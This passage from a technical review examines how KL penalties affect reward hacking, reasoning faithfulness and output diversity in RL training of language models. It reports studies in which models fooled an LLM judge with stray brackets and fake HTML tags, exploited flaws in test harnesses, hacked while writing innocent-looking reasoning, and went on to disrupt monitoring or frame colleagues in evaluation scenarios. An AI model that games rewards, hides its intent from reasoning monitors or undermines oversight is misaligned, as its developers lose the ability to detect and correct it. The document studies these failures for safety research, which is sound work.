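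Gradient regularisation did best at all three sizes, but its lead depends on the reward model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the experiment was repeated twice more, with a new starting policy and a new reward model each time. The KL penalty scored 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent in the three versions, and gradient regularisation scored 28.3, 29.2 and 40.2 percent. Gradient regularisation therefore gained 2 or 3 points over the KL penalty, while changing the starting policy and reward model shifted a method's score by up to 13 points. With the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4 percent.

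On the summarisation task, the evidence for gradient regularisation is weaker still. Its best result with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was 58.4 percent, compared with 62.2 for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1 with resets. The 58.4 figure comes from a single-seed test of design choices, so the comparison may not be fair, but it does not support the claim that gradient regularisation beats a KL penalty everywhere.

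### Fooling a judge

In the last experiments, on GSM8K, either a rule or a judge checked the answers of Qwen2.5 models. The reward included up to 2 points for correctness and several formatting terms that, as the paper lists them, could add up to 3 more. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's output, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The training software then rescaled this score. The table gives true accuracy in percent. Results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds, and no runs used resets.

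| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based reward, the smaller model focused too much on formatting when trained without regularisation. With gradient regularisation, it earned slightly less formatting reward but got more answers right. Ackermann and colleagues count the excessive focus on formatting as mild reward hacking, although the reward explicitly gave points for it.

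The smaller model clearly hacked the judge when trained without regularisation. The judge's score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early. The policy had started to write excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores even though it had been given the correct answer. Heavy tails can't explain this, because the judge's score was bounded. The gradient grew as the hacking began.

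The KL penalty kept the training reward at a more reasonable level, but its effect on accuracy differed greatly between the two models. The larger model failed almost completely without the penalty and clearly improved with it. The smaller model gained only 3.5 points from the penalty, which differences between seeds could explain, since the standard deviations were 3.8 points without it and 1.7 with it. Replacing the rule with the judge had lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 31 points, and gradient regularisation recovered about 20 of them.

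This comparison may understate what the penalty can do. Ackermann and colleagues took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it for this task. They also put the KL term in the loss, where GRPO's usual version can subtract at most 0.05 from a token's advantage, even if the reference model would almost never write that token. That is small compared with the extra point that a strange tag earns from the judge. At the same β, the older penalty in the reward would subtract about 0.69 for each token whose probability had risen from one in a million to near certainty, so a few such tokens would cancel the benefit of fooling the judge. No run tested that version, so the smaller model's result is mainly evidence against GRPO's term at β = 0.05.

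A stronger judge also helped. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller model with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularisation, it reached about the same accuracy in about the same training time as with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation. All the trained policies had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger ones may learn subtler ways to mislead a judge than stray brackets.

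DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to learned rewards and judges, and training with a tuned penalty has usually beaten training with no restraint. The penalty reduces reward hacking but does not reliably prevent it. How much it helps depends on how accurate the reward remains as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the KL does not measure that accuracy. A developer who relies on a penalty still needs to check the policy's outputs against human labels or a separate, stronger judge during training.

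## When the reward is a test or a rule, does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

Many developers dropped the penalty when they moved to rule-based rewards, but a rule can still reward the wrong thing. A program can pass its unit tests by interfering with how they run, and a response can meet every formatting requirement without answering the question. The reference model rarely does either, so a penalty for moving away from it might keep such hacks rare. The coefficients in common use are, in theory, far too small for this. A stronger penalty has slowed hacking in experiments, but it has also slowed useful learning and may make the model's written reasoning less honest.

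### The break-even coefficient

Suppose a hack has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, while honest attempts at the same problem always fail and earn 0. In the ideal optimum of the older recipe, the odds of the hack against an honest attempt are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hack})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})}\approx10^{-6}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model hacks one time in a million, and a hack earns a reward of 1 while other responses earn 0, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is equally likely to hack or not when 1/β is the logarithm of a million, about 13.8. That makes β 0.072. At GRPO's original β of 0.04, the optimal policy hacks about 72,000 times as often as it doesn't. A policy that always hacks has a KL of 13.8 nats from the reference model, so its penalty at that β is 0.55, which is less than the reward of 1. At DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001,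 the penalty for the same KL is only 0.014.

| Reference probability of the hack | Break-even β | Final probability at β = 0.1 | Final probability at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 0.996 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.69 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | 0.02 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.048 | 0.00002 | 0.99 |

The break-even β changes slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. A β of 0.04 would be enough only if the reference model produced the hack less than once in 72 billion outputs.

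The penalty also does not distinguish a rare hack from a rare correct solution. If β is high enough to keep a one-in-a-million hack rare, it will also suppress a correct proof that the reference model finds once in a million attempts.

Hacking is less likely to take over on problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly. The ideal optimum preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs, so an honest solution that starts with probability 0.001 stays a thousand times more likely than a hack that starts at 0.000001, at any β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, therefore describe training at this optimum as a filter. On this account, hacks take over mainly on problems where nothing else earns a reward.

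All of this describes the result of unlimited training, and a real run can differ from it in either direction. The policy can't learn a hack that it never samples, so a run can avoid reward hacking by luck, with or without a penalty. At DAPO's rate of 8,192 outputs per rollout step, a hack that occurs in one in a million outputs appears about once every 122 steps, and one that occurs in one in a billion would probably not appear in 10,000 steps.

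Once a hack appears, GRPO restrains it less than the ideal penalty would. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, and GRPO's KL term subtracts at most 0.04 from that at its original setting. The term's gradient also changes the policy that training converges to. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formula, if only one output is rewarded, its final probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare it was at first. The break-even β is then 1 instead of 0.072.

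### Four models that knew about the flaws

The most direct test of the penalty comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack their coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. They trained four open models on competitive programming problems: Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They deliberately left three flaws in the system that ran the tests, described them in the prompt, and told the model not to exploit them.

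Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the required format for reasoning earned 1. Hacking earned no points of its own, but the team had removed the easier problems, so it was often the only realistic way to pass. The team trained with DAPO, adding back GRPO's KL term with a weight β of 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

All four models learned to hack at most of these values. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. This may not have lasted, because in some longer runs the reward collapsed and the model later learned to hack again. In another six runs, all with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at β = 0.02, the team varied the last part of the prompt, from asking the model to hack to telling it not to. The model learned to hack in all six, earliest when asked to and latest when told not to.

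The larger Olmo model also went through a wider sweep of β values, including 0.1. Lower values led to faster and more consistent hacking, so the penalty had some effect. This loosely fits the break-even calculation. A model that has just read a description of the flaws exploits them far more often than once in a million outputs. If it did so once in 100 outputs, the break-even β would be 0.22, above every value in the sweep.

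Golechha and colleagues may have weakened the penalty further by skipping updates for groups whose outputs all earned the same reward. Early in training, most groups on very hard problems are of this kind, and only the KL term would contribute to their updates. The runs are therefore a fair test of adding a small penalty to DAPO, but keeping those groups might have restrained the models somewhat more.

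Other runs suggest that a model's knowledge of a hack matters more than the penalty. The team removed the descriptions from the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the flaws. They then trained the models with no KL penalty. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did, presumably because they produced the hacks too rarely for training to reinforce them. When the team put the descriptions back in the prompt, all four models learned to hack.

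### Hacking without writing about it

The penalty also had a side effect in the same experiments. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in β had similar hacking rates, but the model trained with β = 0.02 was much more likely to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning. It reasoned as if trying to solve the problem, then submitted a program that exploited a flaw. This is a form of unfaithful reasoning, in which the written reasoning doesn't match what the final output does. It matters for safety because developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

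In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up by the same three researchers on whether the penalty causes this. They used problems that the model solved less than 2 percent of the time and set β to 0 or 0.02. Across three random seeds with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, reasoning was consistently less faithful in the runs with the penalty. In a pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it. A language model judged whether the reasoning was faithful.

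Qwen's 70 percent shows that the penalty isn't the only cause. The researchers suggest that earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had taught Qwen to write honest-looking reasoning regardless of what it did next. A single pair of runs provides little evidence of how much the penalty added.

They explain the Olmo result by treating the penalty as a hidden reward for each token, since the policy scores slightly higher for writing what the reference model would have written. The program has to contain the hack to pass the tests, and the reward for passing far outweighs the penalty. The reasoning doesn't have to mention the hack if the policy can produce it without planning in writing. A hack then earns the same reward for passing whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so even a tiny penalty can determine which kind the policy learns. In these runs, the KL term made up only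 about 2 to 3 percent of the loss.

This should happen only if the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to hack. If it does, outputs with open planning succeed more often, so the reward reinforces the written planning. UK AISI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits in several test environments without writing any reasoning first, and they almost always could. These models wouldn't normally use such exploits, but the result suggests that many hacks don't require written planning.

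The explanation also fits the measured divergence from the reference model on the reasoning tokens, which was much lower in the run with unfaithful reasoning than in a run that rewarded faithful reasoning. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the unfaithful reasoning. The model could have memorised three hacks that worked on every problem, leaving it nothing to reason about, but the Olmo models trained without a penalty learned the same hacks and did write about them.

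GRPO's way of computing the penalty may be partly responsible. Suppose the reference model openly plans a hack in one of 10,000 outputs and carries it out in half of those, but hacks after innocent reasoning in only one of a million outputs. Its hacks are then about 50 times more likely to follow an open plan than innocent reasoning. Both kinds of hack earn the same reward, so the ideal optimum would keep that ratio, and about 98 percent of hacks would come with faithful reasoning.

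GRPO's KL term doesn't preserve this ratio, because it penalises an unusual plan but doesn't penalise innocent reasoning for the very improbable program that follows. With the penalty in the reward, innocent reasoning followed by a hack might no longer incur the smaller penalty. This is an untested conjecture. If it is right, the problem lies more in GRPO's KL term than in KL penalties generally.

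### Two remedies and a possible trade-off

UK AISI tested two ways of restoring faithful reasoning while keeping a penalty. The first applied the KL term only to the final program, not to the reasoning tokens, and roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The drop supports the hidden-reward explanation, but the remaining half must have another source, since no penalty acted on the reasoning directly. Penalizing the program could still affect the reasoning, because the same network produces both.

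The second remedy subtracted 0.5 points when the language model judged the reasoning unfaithful, while passing the tests earned 4 points. Reasoning became almost completely faithful, but the same judge determined the penalty and measured the result, so the policy may partly have learned what satisfies that judge. The researchers say they are unsure whether training on faithfulness has harmful side effects. This remedy also leaves the incentive to hack in place, because a model that states in its reasoning that it will hack the tests, and then does so, still receives the full 4 points.

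Models that hacked with faithful reasoning also had a misalignment rate about three times as high as models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. This rate was measured on tests outside the coding tasks, including scenarios in which the model could disrupt the monitoring of its own behaviour or frame a colleague. It was high both without a penalty and with a penalty plus the faithfulness reward, so the KL term alone doesn't account for the difference. The researchers suggest that a model which repeatedly writes out a plan to cheat may absorb the behaviour more deeply. If so, developers face a trade-off, because faithful reasoning makes cheating easier to see but also makes it spread more.

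That pattern isn't yet well established. In the March study, the smaller Olmo model's overall misalignment score was nearly the same at β = 0 (4.0 percent) and β = 0.02 (4.3 percent), although the model produced much more unfaithful reasoning at β = 0.02. In the larger model's sweep, almost all the misalignment came from the two scenarios above. A threefold difference between rates this low can depend on a fairly small number of responses.

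The researchers call the investigation preliminary. The three hacks were easy and worked on every problem, and leading models may reason more faithfully to begin with. It is also unclear how to score models such as GPT-OSS, which learned to write two separate passages of reasoning and described the hack in only one. Since companies rarely disclose whether they use a KL penalty, UK AISI can't estimate how likely this effect is in commercial training. It recommends that any company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning also disclose indirect pressures on that reasoning, such as a KL penalty.

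### A stronger penalty can stop hacking by stopping learning

Rules can miss what matters in fields other than coding, too. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as the number of words or the use of certain numbers. The program checks only the constraints. In one example, a model had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation, and it passed with a reply that was little more than five digits.

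They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on such prompts and tested it on IFBench, a benchmark of the same kind. A language model also rated how well each response answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. With β at 0.001, the share of responses that met the constraints rose from 22.2 to 41.4 percent, but the average rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and the average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens.

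The team then repeated the training at seven values of β between 0 and 0.05. Stronger penalties protected quality. At β = 0.05, the quality score was 3.98, the same as before training, but only 23.0 percent of responses met the constraints. The gain in meeting constraints was about 4 percent of the gain at β = 0.001.

The ideal optimum doesn't predict this, because at β = 0.05 it would multiply the odds of a response that meets every constraint, relative to one that meets none, by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The trained model presumably stopped far short of the optimum because the penalty slowed learning and training ended after a few passes through the data. In practice, a penalty can therefore block a hack even when its coefficient is well below break-even, as β = 0.1 may have done in some of the Olmo runs. But it does so by slowing the learning of everything the reward encourages, so the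 protection may fade as training continues.

Yoon and colleagues also propose using the reference model in the reward instead. Their method, CALIF, gives the reference model the request without the constraints and computes the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the response. CALIF compares this value with the values for two responses that the reference model wrote before training. The one that followed the constraints sets a lower bound, and the one that ignored them sets an upper bound. A response that scores between the bounds earns an extra 0.1 if it also meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower bound gets no bonus, and one above the upper bound gets no reward.

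The upper bound is there because the policy can also exploit a reward for high probability. When the team rewarded all responses with higher probability under the reference model, the policy produced long, repetitive text, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average length rose to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell to 1.91, lower than after training without a bonus.

With both bounds, 28.8 percent of responses met the constraints and quality was 4.01. CALIF therefore kept about a third of the gain with no loss of quality, whereas the KL penalty had to give up almost all of the gain to do the same. Some of the gain that CALIF gave up came from empty answers, so it was not worth having. CALIF also worked with β set to zero. The comparison with the KL penalty used only the smallest model, and the quality ratings come from one judge, but the difference is large. It is also plausible,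 because CALIF checks whether the response still answers the request, while a KL penalty penalizes any change.

Olmo 3 did well without a penalty, but part of its improvement on IFBench may be reward hacking. In all three pairs of released models that the study compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more of the benchmark's constraints than the version before it, but answered the requests less well. The comparison can't show whether a penalty would have prevented this, or how much smaller the improvement would have been with one.

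### When training suppresses a hack by itself

Li and colleagues describe a case in which training reduces hacking and a penalty hinders that reduction, whereas the argument for a penalty assumes that training makes hacking worse. Their task has 64 problems, each multiplying two single-digit numbers, and 100 possible answers. In the main experiment, a faulty checker accepts the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer ranges from a different one for each problem to the same one for all 64.

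Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer 44 percent of the time. The hack fraction, which is the share of rewarded probability that goes to wrong answers, averaged about 0.13 across the problems. Without a penalty, it fell to 0.025 when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 0.16 on average, though runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. At a learning rate three times higher, the shared wrong answer came to dominate in most runs.

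The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the checker accepts 37 as the answer to 6 × 8 but to no other problem. Each time the model answers 37 to another problem, it earns nothing, and training makes 37 less likely everywhere, including for 6 × 8. If the checker accepts 37 for every problem, rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on the others too. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

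They then added a KL penalty. With β at 0.3 and a separate wrong answer for each problem, the hack fraction didn't change from its starting value. The penalty had prevented the drop in hacking seen without it, and accuracy was 82.1 percent instead of 97.8. If a model keeps a hack fraction of 0.13, its accuracy can't exceed about 87 percent even when every answer earns a reward. The rest of the drop in accuracy comes from wrong answers that earn no reward. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy raises the probability of a right answer from 0.01 under the reference model to only about 0.22, so the hardest problems remain mostly unsolved.

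The experiment is far from real language model training. The network has about 100,000 parameters and answers with two digits. The researchers planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, so it didn't have to discover them. They computed the KL exactly instead of using GRPO's estimate. A β of 0.3 is hundreds of times the values that developers of reasoning models have reported. Even the direction of the effect depends on the learning rate, since very large steps made the model hack more in both cases.

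The numbers therefore don't apply to large models, but the mechanism might. The three flaws in the UK AI Security Institute's coding tasks worked on every problem, like the shared wrong answer, and the models trained on those tasks readily learned to hack. A weak test that misses one bug in one problem is more like the separate wrong answers, and ordinary training on other problems might discourage the model from exploiting it. Li and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but they haven't tested this explanation on a language model.

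### Fixing the reward or the data

A distance penalty applies to every change in the policy, but a developer who knows what a hack looks like can target it directly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for comparing such measures. The model receives a Countdown number puzzle as two short program files, one for its solution and one that tests the solution, and it may edit both. It earns the reward by passing the test, while a separate check that it never sees records whether it really solved the puzzle.

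Only two of eight open models learned to hack when trained with GRPO alone. Several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning when they were first fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Such fine-tuning is a common preliminary step. The fine-tuning data included every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 solutions were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking more than 96 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all.

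The paper lists its GRPO settings but gives no KL coefficient, so we can't tell from these runs whether a penalty would have helped. It may not have, because a penalty can only hold the policy near the reference model, even if that model already hacks. The reference model would normally be the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from the hacks. If it hacked at the rate in its training data, the break-even β would be about 0.23.

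Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking then stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other countermeasure. This required an exact check of every solution, but only once, before training. Warnings in the prompt also reduced hacking, but the model solved fewer puzzles honestly, and with the strictest warning it stopped solving them altogether.

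Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for detected hacks from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, which kept hacking below 20 percent and let honest performance recover. The reduction matters in groups that contain both hacks and honest solutions. If half the outputs in a group are honest and half are hacks, all of them earn 1 without the reduction, so training favours neither kind. With the reduction, the hacks get an advantage of −1. The reduction doesn't help in a group with one hack and seven failures, because even 0.25 is more than the 0 that a failure earns. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25 (leaving aside the reward for correct formatting). The method therefore depends on the model being able to solve a fair share of the problems.

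Experiments with Qwen3-4B on harder programming problems show that detection has to catch even rare hacks. Before training, the model attempted a hack in only 0.09 percent of its outputs, or about once every four steps at 256 outputs per step. That was enough for hacking to overtake honest solutions within about 100 steps, and by the end the model hacked 79 percent of the time. If all those early attempts had earned the reward, the break-even β would have been about 0.14, more than three times GRPO's original setting. The experiments compared ways of detecting and discouraging hacks but did not vary the KL penalty.

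Cancelling the reward for every detected hack kept hacking at about zero when the detector was perfect. Discarding detected hacks from the batch was slightly less effective, because the model kept producing closely related behaviour that the detector allowed. With a detector that was right 90 percent of the time, one of three runs still ended in widespread hacking. A correct solution earned 3 points and proper formatting 0.5, so the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary failure. Deducting 4 points instead would lower the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also penalise honest solutions more when the detector wrongly flags them.

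Developers can also repair the tests, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of repair matters. They gave their small model a checker with both kinds of fault, then removed either the wrong answer shared by every problem or all the separate ones. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7 percent with the first repair and 90.9 percent with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The reward during training was at least 97 percent of the maximum in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have seen the difference.

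## Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Stiennon and colleagues hoped that the KL penalty would stop the policy from always giving the same sort of output. If training reached the ideal optimum, the penalty would preserve diversity, but only among outputs that earn exactly the same reward. At current coefficients, its effect is so weak that ordinary training dynamics can overwhelm it. Researchers also measure diversity in several ways, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

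### Three measures that can disagree

Token entropy is the easiest measure of diversity to record, but it treats a choice between two synonyms like a choice between two methods of proof. Suppose a model picks one of five equally likely methods at the start of a 1,000-token solution. This choice adds log 5, or 1.6 nats, to the total entropy, which is 0.0016 nats per token. An even choice between two synonyms at every tenth token adds 0.069 nats per token, about 40 times as much. The model could therefore lose four of its five methods with hardly any change in its average entropy.

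Pass@k is the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled outputs, regardless of their wording. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@8 is 99.6 percent. If it always solves one and never the other, both scores are 50 percent. Pass@k therefore shows whether a model has stopped solving some problems, but not how many ways it has of solving the rest, since a single method that always works gives a perfect score.

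At large k, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading the reasoning on GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The untrained model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one output contained correct reasoning.

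Counting distinct solutions or styles comes closest to what people usually mean by diversity, but it requires deciding which differences matter. One can compare strings of words, use a second network to compare the meanings of whole texts, or group outputs that do the same job. These methods sometimes give conflicting results on whether training raised or lowered diversity. They can also count wrong or useless outputs as variety.

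### What the ideal optimum preserves

In the older recipe's ideal optimum, the constant Z cancels when we compare two outputs, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1. The two correct solutions from the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, therefore stay at a ratio of 3 to 1 whatever β is, and the penalty never makes the rarer one more common relative to the other.

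Entropy can fall sharply without any loss of this kind. Suppose the remaining probability is split among eight wrong answers, with 0.1 each. Moving all of it to the two correct solutions while keeping their proportions the same cuts entropy from 2.28 to 0.56 nats. With right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k can't fall at the ideal optimum, because the probability of a correct output on each training problem only goes up.

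The result is different when rewards are unequal, and small gaps are common. A reward model almost never gives two outputs the same score. Under a length penalty like DAPO's, a correct answer loses 0.1 in reward for about every 410 tokens beyond the threshold. The table shows the final odds in favour of the higher-reward output when two outputs differ by 0.1 in reward and the reference model writes both equally often. The last two columns assume that these are the only possible outputs.

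| β | KL in the reward (reverse KL) | Forward KL | GRPO with large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 400 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 5.2 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 200 | 4 million |

The forward KL column uses the optimum from Tang and Munos's simulation, and the GRPO column uses Vojnovic and Yun's formula. GRPO's odds are high even at β = 0.1 because standardising the rewards gives a reward gap of 0.1 the same advantages as a gap of 1. At β = 0.001, the worse output would appear about once in every 500 DAPO rollout steps.

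*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents this sort of collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and the model would then almost never produce that output.

### How equally good solutions get lost

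With no penalty, any split of probability between two equally rewarded solutions is equally good, so the final split depends on the path training takes. Ordinary policy gradients favour the solution that is already more common. If each output has its own logit, the average gradient on that logit is the output's probability times its advantage, so the common solution's logit rises more than the rare one's at every step.

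In the earlier example, the two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and a single wrong answer has 0.8. By the time accuracy reaches 99 percent, the odds between the correct solutions have gone from 3 to 1 to about 39 to 1. This calculation uses exact average gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the change. The natural policy gradient would have left the odds at 3 to 1.

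In real training, each update also depends on which answers happen to be sampled. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, isolate the effect of this randomness with a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with a reward of 1. On average, such training leaves every probability unchanged, at least for small steps. But if two answers start at 0.5 each and an update moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and it falls just as much if the update goes the other way. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls provided that entropy is a concave function of the network's parameters along each update, although individual updates can still raise it.

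They also tried giving every sample a reward of −1. Entropy rose in most updates, as expected when common outputs are penalized most often, but rarer and larger drops outweighed the increases, as their theorem predicts. GRPO is less exposed to this kind of drift than their experiment suggests, because a group with identical rewards has advantages of zero, so the noise acts only while the policy still fails some of the time.

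Adding a penalty gives the objective a preferred ratio again. That ratio doesn't depend on β, but the loss from departing from it is proportional to β, so a small β does little to hold a real model to it. Dropping the rarer of the two solutions entirely raises the KL by log(4/3), about 0.29 nats. If a correct answer is worth 1, this lowers the objective by 0.029 at β = 0.1 and by only 0.0003 at β = 0.001.

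*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward causes the collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. If training treats this divisor as a constant, the larger reward for a rare outcome exactly offsets its rarity, and the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. A language model can reach the same answer through many different texts, so the method requires an estimate of how often the policy reaches each answer.

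Huang and colleagues propose a narrower penalty called Conditional KL. It penalises changes in the mix of correct outputs but leaves the policy freer to shift probability from wrong outputs to correct ones. An ordinary KL penalty discourages both kinds of change, although only the first reduces variety among correct outputs.

### Is the objective itself to blame?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses the odds formula above to argue that the training objective itself often favors low diversity, and that better exploration or more computing power would not fix this. The paper also rejects the usual rule of thumb that reverse KL concentrates probability on one mode (a peak in the distribution) while forward KL covers them all.

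That rule comes from fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps, where minimising reverse KL puts the bell on one hump and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both humps, so either divergence can lead it to the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the penalty also helps determine the target distribution. A reverse KL penalty makes the target the exponential optimum, while a forward KL penalty gives a different distribution, which may also have a single peak.

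To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two of its modes had high rewards, and the reference model favoured the one with reward 0.75 (log-probability −4.05) over the one with reward 1 (log-probability −5.95). By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. The trained policy's preference did switch to the mode with the higher reward when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10.

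They originally claimed that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. For small coefficients, the direction also matters a good deal, as the difference between 200 and 10⁴³ in the table above shows, though both directions leave the worse output rare. The ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, gives more weight to the type of penalty and describes its role as more nuanced than either label suggests.

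The phrase "designed to collapse" also describes the objective better when rewards are unequal than when they are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. By that definition, a policy that favors one of two equally rewarded correct answers by 99 to 1 isn't diverse, even if the objective only preserved that ratio from the reference model.

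Their remedy, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the reward so that all good outputs end up equally likely. In each batch it finds the good output z that the reference model considers most probable, and gives every good output y the reward

$$r_{\text{new}}(y)=r(z)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

An output counts as good if its reward is above a chosen threshold, and other outputs keep their old rewards. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 and β = 0.1, the rarer solution's reward rises from 1 to 1.11, just enough to make the two solutions equally likely. With a reverse KL penalty, the reference probability of a good output cancels out of the objective, so MARA amounts to an entropy bonus that applies only to good outputs.

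GX-Chen and colleagues' theory also shows a drawback of MARA. At the ordinary optimum, a fairly common legitimate solution remains much more likely than a rare hack that earns the same reward. MARA would make the two equally likely, as long as the hack passes the threshold, so it suits tasks where the reward is trustworthy. It also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so a method that can be written in a thousand ways will still be far more likely than one that can be written in ten.

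### MARA in practice

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. When they trained it without MARA, using a range of KL coefficients and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer nearly every time. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

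Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred. This fits the idea that training passes on the reference model's bias. But the ideal optimum would have kept some 2s, and the remaining collapsed runs favoured 2, which the ideal optimum would never do. Noise and the pull toward whichever answer is currently ahead must therefore explain part of the result. The experiment supports the remedy better than it supports the claim that correct optimisation causes the collapse.

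They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model, and scored ten responses to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm whose baseline is the mean reward of the other outputs in the group. A second reward model, not used in training, provided the quality score.

| Training | Quality | Variety of word strings | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of response (of 10) |
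|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After GRPO training, the model used a wider range of phrases, its responses were closer to one another in meaning, and the number of distinct kinds of response hardly changed. Whether diversity rose, fell or stayed the same therefore depends on the measure. MARA with forward KL has the best score for distinct responses, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so its lead over GRPO is suggestive at most.

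Their last experiment comes closest to a test of penalty strength outside mathematics and language. They trained a model that writes molecules as strings of text, and rewarded molecules that should bind to a target protein and be possible to synthesise. The existing algorithm, REINVENT, keeps the pull toward the original model fixed and multiplies the reward by a number σ, so σ is equivalent to 1/β. Values of 128, 256 and 512 for σ correspond to roughly 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002 for β.

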